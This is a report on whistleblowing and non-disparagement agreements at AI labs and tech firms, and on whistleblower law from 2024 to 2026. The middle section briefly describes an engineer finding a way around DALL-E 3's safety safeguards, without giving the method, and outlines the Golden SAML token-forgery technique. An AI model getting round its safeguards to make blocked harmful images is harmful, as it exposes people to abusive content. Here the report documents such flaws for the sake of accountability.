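In summer 2024 Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, acknowledged in an online discussion that the company had also included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, and that it had never tied them to vested equity.

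McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point. A former employee replied that their agreement had been clear and had explicitly banned any mention of its existence or terms. Anthropic then answered that it was not denying that it had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements.

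One participant in the discussion defended the company by saying that both clauses are common in severance templates. They protect an employer from a disgruntled former employee whose story it cannot easily answer without legal risk. Someone who refused to sign Anthropic's agreement would lose severance pay, usually worth weeks or months of salary, but would keep everything already earned, so Anthropic probably put much less pressure on people than OpenAI did. But Anthropic's ban on mentioning the agreement hid it from outsiders as effectively as OpenAI's did, and Anthropic disclosed the practice only after people began asking about it, weeks after the OpenAI story broke.

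Anthropic promised not to enforce old agreements against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. It did not release everyone from those agreements, and it said it would still honour mutual ones. McCandlish did not mention security separately. A concern about stolen model weights would probably count as a safety concern, but a cautious former employee might want that confirmed in writing.

### The Right to Warn letter

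On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI or still did, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, the research engineer who later testified to the Senate. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic.

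Six of the signatories, four current and two former OpenAI employees, were anonymous. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the current employees feared retaliation. Their anonymity is evidence of that fear, but it does not show that OpenAI would have punished them. The thirteen signatories are also a small fraction of the people who have worked at these labs, and one of them, Nanda, said he signed on principle and had nothing in particular to warn about at either of his employers.

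The full text of the letter is in an appendix to *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024). The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with a person's vested economic benefits.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
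3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns publicly as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories said that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, an engineer might find that hundreds of colleagues could copy a lab's most advanced model. If no law sets a standard for protecting models, the lab may have done nothing illegal, and the engineer may have no protection against being dismissed for reporting the problem.

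Bullock and Arnold give the same account of the law. The most important existing protection for employees of frontier labs was California's whistleblower statute, which covers only reports of legal violations. By contrast, federal employees could report "substantial and specific" dangers, and railway workers could report hazardous safety or security conditions, without having to show that anyone had broken a law. Later bills in Congress and California tried to give AI workers similar protection.

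The fourth request was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protections in general but argued that publishing a frontier lab's confidential information could be "outright dangerous", however good the intentions. He thought the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary. He also warned that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they might later go public. That would weaken oversight, because outsiders depend on insiders who know what is going on.

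Achiam's description of the request was too broad. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. But until then they wanted employees to be free to go public. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, so in practice the employee would often decide.

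His objection is strongest for security concerns. An employee who publishes the details of an unrepaired flaw may help the thieves they are warning about. A confidential report to a regulator or a technically competent outside body avoids this problem, so the second request suits these concerns much better than the fourth.

OpenAI did not accept or reject the four principles in its reply to the New York Times. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and that employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. The hotline partly meets the second principle, but the signatories had also asked for a route to regulators and an independent organisation. They had explained that their confidentiality agreements allowed them to take concerns only to the companies that might be failing to address them.

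Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who represented the group without charge, described employees as "an important line of safety defence" that would disappear if they could not speak without punishment. The letter named inequality, misinformation and loss of control over AI systems as the main risks, and did not report any security failure.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

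The Right to Warn letter asked labs to change their behaviour voluntarily. A few weeks later, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), arguing that OpenAI had already broken the law. On 1 July their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the SEC's chair to ask for an investigation. The Washington Post made Kohn's letter public on 13 July in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*.

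They relied mainly on Rule 21F-17(a). Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) explains that this rule prohibits any action that impedes a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Companies often break it with contracts that forbid employees to speak to outsiders and make no exception for the SEC. OpenAI was not publicly traded, but Whistleblower Network News reported that the SEC's rules apply to privately held companies too.

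Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the whistleblowers' law firm, listed four alleged violations in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). Three of these were that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, that employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and that employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements contained violations.

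The fourth violation the whistleblowers alleged was that OpenAI had made employees give up their right to whistleblower awards from the SEC. Someone whose information leads to a successful SEC case can receive 10 to 30 percent of what the agency collects if the penalties exceed $1 million, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). An employee who gave up that right would take the risk of reporting without any prospect of a reward.

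Of the four, the requirement for prior consent is the most troubling for oversight. Employees who must ask the company for permission to speak to the authorities reveal their concern and their identity to it, and the company can then refuse. But the public knows about this clause only from the whistleblowers' account, because the contracts attached to their complaint have remained confidential. The claim that OpenAI's agreements were illegal is also an allegation.

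Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, to make the company inform current and former employees of their rights, and to fine it for each improper agreement. He argued that the SEC should pursue the matter despite OpenAI's reforms in May. In 2015 the SEC had penalised the engineering company KBR in the first case of this kind, even though KBR had agreed to fix its wording and contact the employees concerned. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan had agreed to pay $18 million for violating the same rule.

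OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong responded that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that the company had made important changes to its exit papers, according to Gadgetblog's *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs*. This may well have been true in July, but the complaint was about agreements people had signed earlier.

On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about the complaint, after his staff had twice asked OpenAI staff for records. Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted each request. The answers would have shown how the alleged consent clause worked in practice. He also asked for the revised agreements and for the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation, and set a deadline of 15 August.

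The SEC responded to the complaint in 2024 but gave no details, and it does not appear to have published any outcome since. Outsiders can infer little from this, because the SEC does not normally announce when it has looked into a company and decided not to act. Debevoise wrote in March 2026 that the agency had put less emphasis on enforcing Rule 21F-17. But it still enforced the rule in May 2026, when it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from reporting wrongdoing.

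A victory for the whistleblowers would have done only a little to protect security warnings, because the rule protects communication with the SEC about securities law. An engineer who knew that a lab was guarding its model weights badly would have a matter for the SEC only if the lab might also have violated securities law, for example by misleading investors about its security.

### William Saunders's testimony on security

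On 17 September 2024 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on what insiders knew about AI companies. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), the witnesses included Helen Toner (formerly on OpenAI's board), Margaret Mitchell (formerly of Google) and William Saunders.

Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there. In his written statement, he told the senators that the company had not made its internal security a priority, whatever it said in public. He said there had been "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have allowed him "or hundreds of other engineers" to get around access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

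Saunders did not give dates for these periods or say how long they lasted. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022 and he left in February 2024, so any weakness that exposed the finished model while he worked there must have existed at some time between those dates. A hacker was reading OpenAI's internal forum during part of that time, in early 2023, but Saunders did not connect the two, and the hacker reportedly never reached the systems that held the models.

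Saunders's claim is about the models themselves, and their theft would be more serious than the theft of forum discussions. A lab where hundreds of engineers can bypass the access controls does not meet RAND's level 3, where protection against insiders begins. He did not say that anyone had stolen a model, and a thief would still have had to get a very large file out of the company unnoticed.

*Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* quotes his explanation for the weakness at the hearing: one of OpenAI's goals was to maintain "research velocity", so it was "reluctant to do things that might slow down researchers". This is plausible, because strict access controls make engineers wait for permission to use the models they work on. They notice the delay every day, while a prevented theft goes unnoticed. A company might justify accepting some risk to avoid delays,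 but it is hard to justify leaving hundreds of people able to take its most valuable asset.

The claim supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about OpenAI's security, but the two men are not fully independent witnesses. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, and Saunders wrote about that team's work as something that "we" had to figure out. They may have heard about the same problems from the same colleagues. Still, Saunders added a specific claim that OpenAI's records of access permissions and repaired vulnerabilities could confirm or refute. He also made the claim to Congress under his own name, and knowingly making a false statement there can be a crime.

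OpenAI does not appear to have answered this specific claim. Matt Knight's statement two months earlier that the company had long invested in security could be true even if Saunders is right, since a company can spend heavily on security and still leave serious gaps. Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, but he doubted it would be ready in time. Without a reply from the company or an outside check of its records, his account remains credible but unconfirmed.

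Saunders did not say that he had reported the vulnerabilities while he worked at OpenAI, or that the company had punished him for anything. He wrote that he resigned because he had lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions on their own. Most of his statement was about safety, including rushed testing and the risk that models could help create biological weapons. His testimony is therefore evidence about OpenAI's security, but it provides very little evidence about how the company treated people who complained about it.

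He asked the senators for a clear point of contact in government for employees with concerns, legal protection for whistleblowers, and mandatory third-party testing before and after a model's release. His warning was fairly safe to publish, since he described past vulnerabilities in two sentences and gave no technical details that a thief could use. But when he left OpenAI in February 2024, its standard exit papers still included a lifelong ban on criticizing the company. OpenAI did not promise to stop enforcing the ban until May, after the press had exposed it.

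## Security warnings from engineers at Microsoft and Meta

William Saunders told the Senate about security weaknesses at OpenAI but did not say whether he had reported them while he worked there. Three engineers at larger companies have given fuller accounts of what they reported and to whom. Shane Jones and Andrew Harris worked at Microsoft, and Attaullah Baig worked at WhatsApp, which Meta owns. Each took a specific weakness to several levels of management over months or years. Microsoft refused both engineers' requests but had not dismissed either of them when their stories became public. Meta fired Baig for what it says was poor performance.

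Both companies build AI, but only Jones's warning was about an AI model. Harris found a flaw in login software, and Baig complained about access to WhatsApp users' data.

### Shane Jones and the safeguards on DALL-E 3

In early December 2023 Jones, a principal software engineering lead, found a way around some of the safeguards that stop OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, from making harmful pictures. Microsoft's image tool, Copilot Designer, used the same model. Jones did not work directly on Copilot, according to Windows Central, and found the flaw through his own research. He called it a security vulnerability because it let users make images the safeguards were supposed to block, but it was closer to a safety problem because it did not expose the model's weights or anyone's data.

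Most of what the public knows comes from *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), a letter Jones sent to a committee of Microsoft's board on 6 March 2024 with his earlier letters attached. By his account, Microsoft told him to report the flaw to OpenAI himself, and he did. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, writes that he received no response. On 14 December 2023, he published an open letter on LinkedIn that urged OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3 and said the flaw was still there. He promptly told Microsoft, which had an observer on that board, about the open letter.

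Jones's manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete the post. The manager said the lawyers would email their reasons shortly, but that Jones must not wait for them. Jones deleted the post. He says he asked for the reasons repeatedly over the next month and never got them.

Microsoft may have had a respectable reason for its demand. Jones, its employee, was announcing an unrepaired flaw in a partner's product that Microsoft also sold, and readers might have gone looking for the flaw. However, he had not explained how to exploit it, and he had written that the opinions were his own. As he describes it, the demand covered only the public post, so he could perhaps still have written to OpenAI's board privately. He never learned whether Microsoft had passed his letter on.

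On 30 January 2024 Jones wrote to two senators, a congressman and Washington State's attorney general about what he called Microsoft's efforts to silence him. A week earlier, the news site 404 Media had reported on explicit fake images of Taylor Swift, allegedly made by a group that shared ways around the safeguards on tools such as Microsoft Designer. Jones cited the images as the kind of abuse he had feared, but he did not claim that the group had used the flaw he found. He later met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

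By March most of Jones's complaint was no longer about that flaw. He had sent Microsoft's board more than 200 examples of worrying images from Copilot Designer, some of which came from innocent requests. The words "car accident", for instance, could produce an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. When the company refused, he suggested adding warnings and changing the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2024), that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems. If so, Microsoft could have made its tool safer without waiting for a better model.

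Jones quotes Microsoft as saying publicly that it had "established robust internal reporting channels to properly investigate and remediate any issues", but he described a much weaker system. He said reports to the company's Office of Responsible AI went to an email address that reached five people, and the sender got no tracking number. He also said a senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the people running it. These details are still allegations, but Microsoft could easily check them.

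Jones also wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. Neither the FTC nor the attorney general appears to have announced any finding on his complaints, and no court seems to have considered them.

He asked Microsoft to handle reports about AI as well as it handled reports about cybersecurity, for which he thought it had a robust system. Three months later, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation showing how Microsoft had treated Andrew Harris under that system.

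### Andrew Harris and the login flaw

Harris had worked on security for the US Defense Department before he joined Microsoft in 2014. Two years later, while investigating a break-in at a large technology company, he began studying a Microsoft product called Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS). It let employees log in once to use both their organisation's own servers and its cloud services.

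After someone logged in, AD FS issued a digital pass, called a token, signed with a secret key. Cloud services trusted any token with the right signature. Harris realised that an intruder on an organisation's own servers could steal the key and forge tokens for any user, including those with the most access. The intruder's activity would look like an ordinary employee's. In 2018 he and a colleague worked out that a forged token would also bypass extra login checks, such as codes sent by text message.

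Harris told his supervisors, and his boss, Nick DiCola, sent him to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that decides which reported flaws need fixing. The team declined to act because an attacker would first have to break into a customer's own server. It argued that this was the "security boundary" and that what happened afterwards did not count. An organisation with an intruder on its servers already has a serious problem, but this flaw also made the cloud only as safe as those servers, while Microsoft was telling customers that the cloud was the safest place for their data.

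He then went to the product's managers. He accepted that a permanent repair would take time, so he proposed that Microsoft tell customers to turn off the single login in the meantime. According to Harris, everyone agreed that the problem was huge but would not agree to move quickly.

Harris says that a product manager, Mark Morowczynski, gave him several reasons. A public warning would alert attackers to the flaw. Turning off the single login would stop federal employees from reaching the cloud with the smart cards that government rules required them to use. That could alienate a major customer and hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract. Microsoft would also lose an advantage over Okta, a competitor whose users had to log in twice. Harris recalls being told that the choice was "a business decision, not a technical one".

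The objection about smart cards was reasonable, since federal agencies would have had trouble working without them. The argument for secrecy also had some merit, but it became much weaker in 2017, when the security firm CyberArk published the same technique under the name "Golden SAML" and showed how to carry it out. Attackers could then read about it, but Microsoft still had not warned customers who missed CyberArk's post.

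Harris raised the issue again with the response team and the product managers, who did not change their position. He then appealed to more senior supervisors, including Bharat Shah, the vice president who oversaw the response team, but they told him to take it back to that team. Harris later said of Microsoft, "There's no place to go," and pointed out that the company had nothing like an inspector general.

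On a visit to the New York Police Department, a large customer, he did persuade Matthew Fraser, then a senior IT official there, to turn off the single login. Fraser confirmed the meeting to ProPublica. In August 2020 Harris resigned and joined CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft. He says he raised the flaw one last time in his exit interview with Shah, who listened but did not comment.

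### The SolarWinds attacks

Four months after Harris left, news broke that Russian state hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from the company SolarWinds. The code gave them a way into the networks of companies and government agencies. They then used the AD FS flaw to take data from several federal agencies, including the one that maintains US nuclear weapons, and to get into dozens of Treasury email accounts. Microsoft now advised customers to turn off the single login, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

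With Harris's remedy in place, the attack would probably still have happened but done less damage. The remedy would not have kept the hackers out, since they entered through SolarWinds' updates and by other routes, but it would have made it harder for them to move from a victim's own servers into the cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in 2021 that the hackers had used Golden SAML in 15% of the 60 cases the company had identified, or nine cases. He acknowledged that there were certainly other victims.

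Smith also told Congress that Microsoft's security staff learned of the technique at "precisely the same time" as everyone else, from the 2017 publication. Harris says he had reported it to them before then. Smith may not have known about Harris's reports, but if Harris is right, Congress received a false account of when Microsoft first knew of the technique.

Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It replied that it had reviewed the issue several times and that its assessment "was aligned with the industry consensus". CyberArk's experience partly supports the claim of consensus. Before publishing, the firm described the technique to about ten security researchers from various companies, and they were dismissive. According to SC Media, Microsoft also stressed that SAML, the standard for the tokens, had no "inherent vulnerabilities". That is compatible with Harris's account, because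 the attack he described relied on stealing a key from AD FS.

Harris works for a competitor, and much of his account of the meetings rests on his memory. But DiCola confirmed referring Harris to the response team, and three other former colleagues remembered Harris complaining about the product group. His warnings are therefore well supported. The commercial motive remains an allegation, although Microsoft has had the chance to deny it and has not. Former employees also described a general reason to expect such a motive: product managers' pay depended on releasing new features, so they gained little by fixing old ones.

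No court or agency appears to have ruled on how Microsoft handled his reports. After a different attack in 2023, in which hackers linked to China read senior US officials' email, the federal Cyber Safety Review Board found that the company's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". In testimony prepared for Congress in June 2024, Smith accepted responsibility for every issue in a highly critical government report, according to an interview published by radio station WFDD.

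ProPublica does not report that Microsoft punished Harris. A count of dismissals would therefore omit his case, even though the refusal left customers exposed to an attack that later happened.

### Attaullah Baig's complaints about WhatsApp

Baig joined WhatsApp in September 2021. He says a security exercise soon showed that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could copy it without leaving a record. Saunders described a similar weakness at OpenAI, where he said hundreds of engineers could have taken its models. Baig also says WhatsApp had no complete list of the data it collected, and that intruders were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day.

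CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* (2025) describes a long series of warnings by Baig. He raised his concerns with supervisors and, in August and September 2022, with a group of executives. He argued that the weaknesses violated a privacy order the FTC imposed on the company in 2020. In January 2024 he wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its top lawyer, accusing Meta's central security team of falsifying reports. He filed a complaint with the SEC that November and told Zuckerberg about it in December.

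Baig says the trouble started much earlier, three days after he first disclosed his concerns, when a supervisor who had praised him three months before told him that he was not performing well. His supervisor Suren Verma allegedly called a security report that executives had requested "the worst doc I have seen in my life". Baig says that later performance reviews cited his cybersecurity complaints as a reason for marking him down. If they did, the reviews are much better evidence of retaliation than the timing of the criticism.

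Meta told Baig in February 2025 that it would include him in layoffs for poor performance. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) dates his firing to that month, while CyberScoop gives 11 April. Both may be right if Meta gave him notice in February and his employment ended in April.

Baig sued Meta in September 2025, asking for his job back, lost pay and damages. Carl Woog, a WhatsApp vice president, replied that an employee dismissed for poor performance had gone public with "distorted claims". Another spokesperson said Baig had been a software engineering manager with several directors above him, never head of security. Baig's lawyer sent Bloomberg reporters emails in which Meta employees called him head of security. Whether he knew about the access matters more than his exact title, and a software engineering manager working on security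 could have known.

The company also pointed out that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a US agency that investigates some retaliation complaints, had dismissed his complaint. In a February 2025 letter, OSHA explained that his reports probably did not qualify for protection and that Meta's repeated concerns about his performance or behaviour broke the link between his reports and any punishment.

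This is the strongest evidence on Meta's side, especially as OSHA found those concerns in documents Baig had provided. But he claims that the criticism of his performance was part of the retaliation. If he is right, that criticism cannot independently explain what happened to him. He took the claim to court because, according to his lawsuit, more than 180 days had passed without a final decision from the agency.

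### The present state of Baig's lawsuit

Baig sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars publicly traded companies from retaliating against employees who report certain types of fraud (OnLabor, 2026). On 23 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case but let him try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), Beeler found that he had not sufficiently alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosures, and that he had not set out the elements of securities fraud or wire fraud.

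Kim (2026), in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*, gives as a further reason that the security head's reports had nothing to do with internal accounting controls. In July 2024, a judge in New York similarly ruled in the SEC's case against SolarWinds that cybersecurity controls were not accounting controls, according to Baker McKenzie's *SolarWinds landmark ruling*. The judge still let the SEC pursue its claim that SolarWinds had misled investors about its security.

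Baig has since filed a fourth version of his complaint, and Meta has asked the judge to dismiss it permanently. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* summarises Meta's argument that he was repeating theories the court had already rejected. Meta also argued that he had still not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about the reports he says the law protects. His letter to Zuckerberg does not prove that they knew, because Zuckerberg may not have told them about it. No later ruling appears to have been reported.

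The March ruling addressed whether the law protected the reports as Baig described them. It did not decide whether 1,500 engineers had that access or why Meta fired him.

### Where ordinary software differs from a frontier model

Outsiders can test a product that millions of people use. CyberArk found the flaw Harris had found without his help, and anyone with access to Copilot Designer could repeat Jones's request for a picture of a car accident. But few people outside a lab can examine the access controls around its unreleased models. Baig's complaint is the closest of the three to this problem, because it concerned what a company's own staff could reach on its internal systems.

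Customers could also protect themselves from the AD FS flaw by changing a setting, as the New York police did, but a lab's customers cannot protect its model weights. An attack on many organisations is also likely to be discovered eventually because so many victims are looking for it, whereas a lab that ignored a warning like Harris's might never find out that someone had copied its model.

AI labs also have a stronger commercial reason to listen to security warnings than Microsoft had. The flaw Harris reported mainly endangered Microsoft's customers, although the SolarWinds hackers breached Microsoft as well. A lab whose model weights were stolen would lose its own most valuable asset. But that gives the lab a commercial reason to prevent only its own losses, and a hostile state could use a stolen model to harm many people who have no dealings with the lab.

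## Whistleblower laws and company reporting rules, 2024 to 2026

Attaullah Baig's lawsuit against Meta has failed so far because the judge found that the law he sued under did not cover his reports as he described them. In 2024 an engineer who reported weak protection for model weights would probably have had the same problem. California partly solved this problem in September 2025, and in August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower rules began to cover its AI law. Congress had three proposals, two of them nearly identical, but had enacted none by early December 2026.

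### California's general statute and SB 53

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, forbids employers in every industry to punish employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. Employees can report to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, identifies two gaps that matter for AI. The statute excludes contractors, whom labs often hire to test models, and it does not protect someone who reports a danger that involves no violation of law.

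California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, protects some reports of dangers that break no law. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. In January 2026 LawAI knew of only two developers above the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. LawAI relied on public information, so it may have missed others.

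The new protection applies to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A lab may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. Section 1102.5 still protects other employees who report that a lab has broken SB 53, but not those who report lawful but dangerous conduct.

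It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. Critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to model weights that leads to loss of property, so LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading could include only safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. On either reading, an engineer who found a security flaw while doing other work, as Shane Jones did at Microsoft, would be less certain of protection than someone on the security team.

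SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who sues must show that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The lab must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. This rule could decide a dispute like Leopold Aschenbrenner's, in which the two sides give different reasons for the dismissal.

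SB 53's protections help only people whose reports qualify. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies. Her concerns were about safety rather than security and would be hard to fit into the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

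A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order before trial. The judge must consider whether the lab's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. If the employee wins, the court can make the lab pay the employee's legal fees. LawAI notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, while other violations of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million each. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company with over $500 million in revenue, so any deterrent has to come from employees' lawsuits.

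### How a lab's own promises can protect its staff

The most useful part of SB 53 for warnings about model weights may be outside its whistleblower section. Every large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". It must also follow the framework and not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. A lab that breaks its published security rules therefore breaks the law, and any employee can report the violation under section 1102.5 without having to estimate how many deaths a stolen model might cause.

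How well this works depends on what the lab has promised. If the framework requires two people to approve any copying of weights, an engineer who finds that one person can do it alone has clear evidence of a violation. If the lab promises only "appropriate" controls, the engineer has to argue about what "appropriate" means. The law therefore gives labs a reason to write vaguely. A lab may also redact the published framework to protect its cybersecurity, but it must keep the full version for five years. This exception is sensible because attackers can read the framework too, but it means that sometimes only insiders can tell whether the lab has kept its word.

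Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations internally. The company must update the employee monthly and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. Under this rule, OpenAI's board could have learned of a concern like Aschenbrenner's without his bypassing his managers.

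SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which may be easy if only a few people can use the reporting channel or knew about the problem. LawAI also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" the report to have a claim under SB 53 if the company retaliates. An employee who reports honestly but with too little evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the law.

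### New York and the European Union

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors. It protects reports of legal violations and of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no one has broken a law. Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, but must usually try to tell the employer first. Those who win a case can get their jobs back with lost pay, and sometimes punitive damages. Debevoise lists this section and California's section 1102.5 as laws under which people dismissed after warning about AI safeguards might sue. New York's law would do little for most frontier-lab staff, because they work in California.

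The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer at work because of a report. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving relatives out, because spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. Under the directive, people can report through an internal channel or go straight to a public authority. National laws must provide compensation, and an employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove it had another reason.

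The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models, and the hardware that holds them, with adequate cybersecurity, so someone who reports that a lab guards its weights badly is reporting a possible violation of the law. On this point the EU's rules are simpler than California's, where the security duty comes from the lab's own framework. But the EU's whistleblower directive works through member states' national laws, so it would help an engineer in Dublin far more than one in San Francisco.

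### The three proposals in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and contractors. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone at the company they reasonably believe has the authority to deal with the problem.

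The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", which it defines as "any failure or lapse in security" that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An engineer who reported poorly secured model weights would not need to show that anyone was in danger.

Bullock and Arnold read this definition as covering algorithmic secrets as well as weights, but the bill defines the technology as an "artificial system", such as software or a data system. A training method that exists only in chat messages and people's memories might not count. The definition also covers only the acquisition of technology, so it would not obviously apply to a lab's own agent breaking into another company's computers. Someone who warned about that could use the bill's other category, an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond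 appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. A successful claimant would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. The bill would also ban discrimination in "post-employment" terms, which might stop a lab from excluding a whistleblower from share sales, as OpenAI once threatened to do.

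The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) has had plenty of support but made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chair of the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, which has jurisdiction over the bill, to support it. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action after the bill's referral to that committee in May 2025. Only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it.

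In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote. Grassley's 2025 bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment extends protection to them. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's version had passed only in committee. In early December Congress had still not finished the bill or settled whether it would include the amendment.

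The third proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is much broader. It is a 269-page discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Section 113 would ban retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues say all three proposals would protect internal and external reports and ban agreements that force disputes into arbitration, but they consider Grassley's bill the strongest.

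The House draft also treats unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt and no property is lost, whereas SB 53's definitions require some harm.

The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office wrote that whistleblower standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce those standards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, objected that the draft would turn the present floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Some Californian employees could lose whistleblower protection if the final wording of section 113 is narrower than SB 53.

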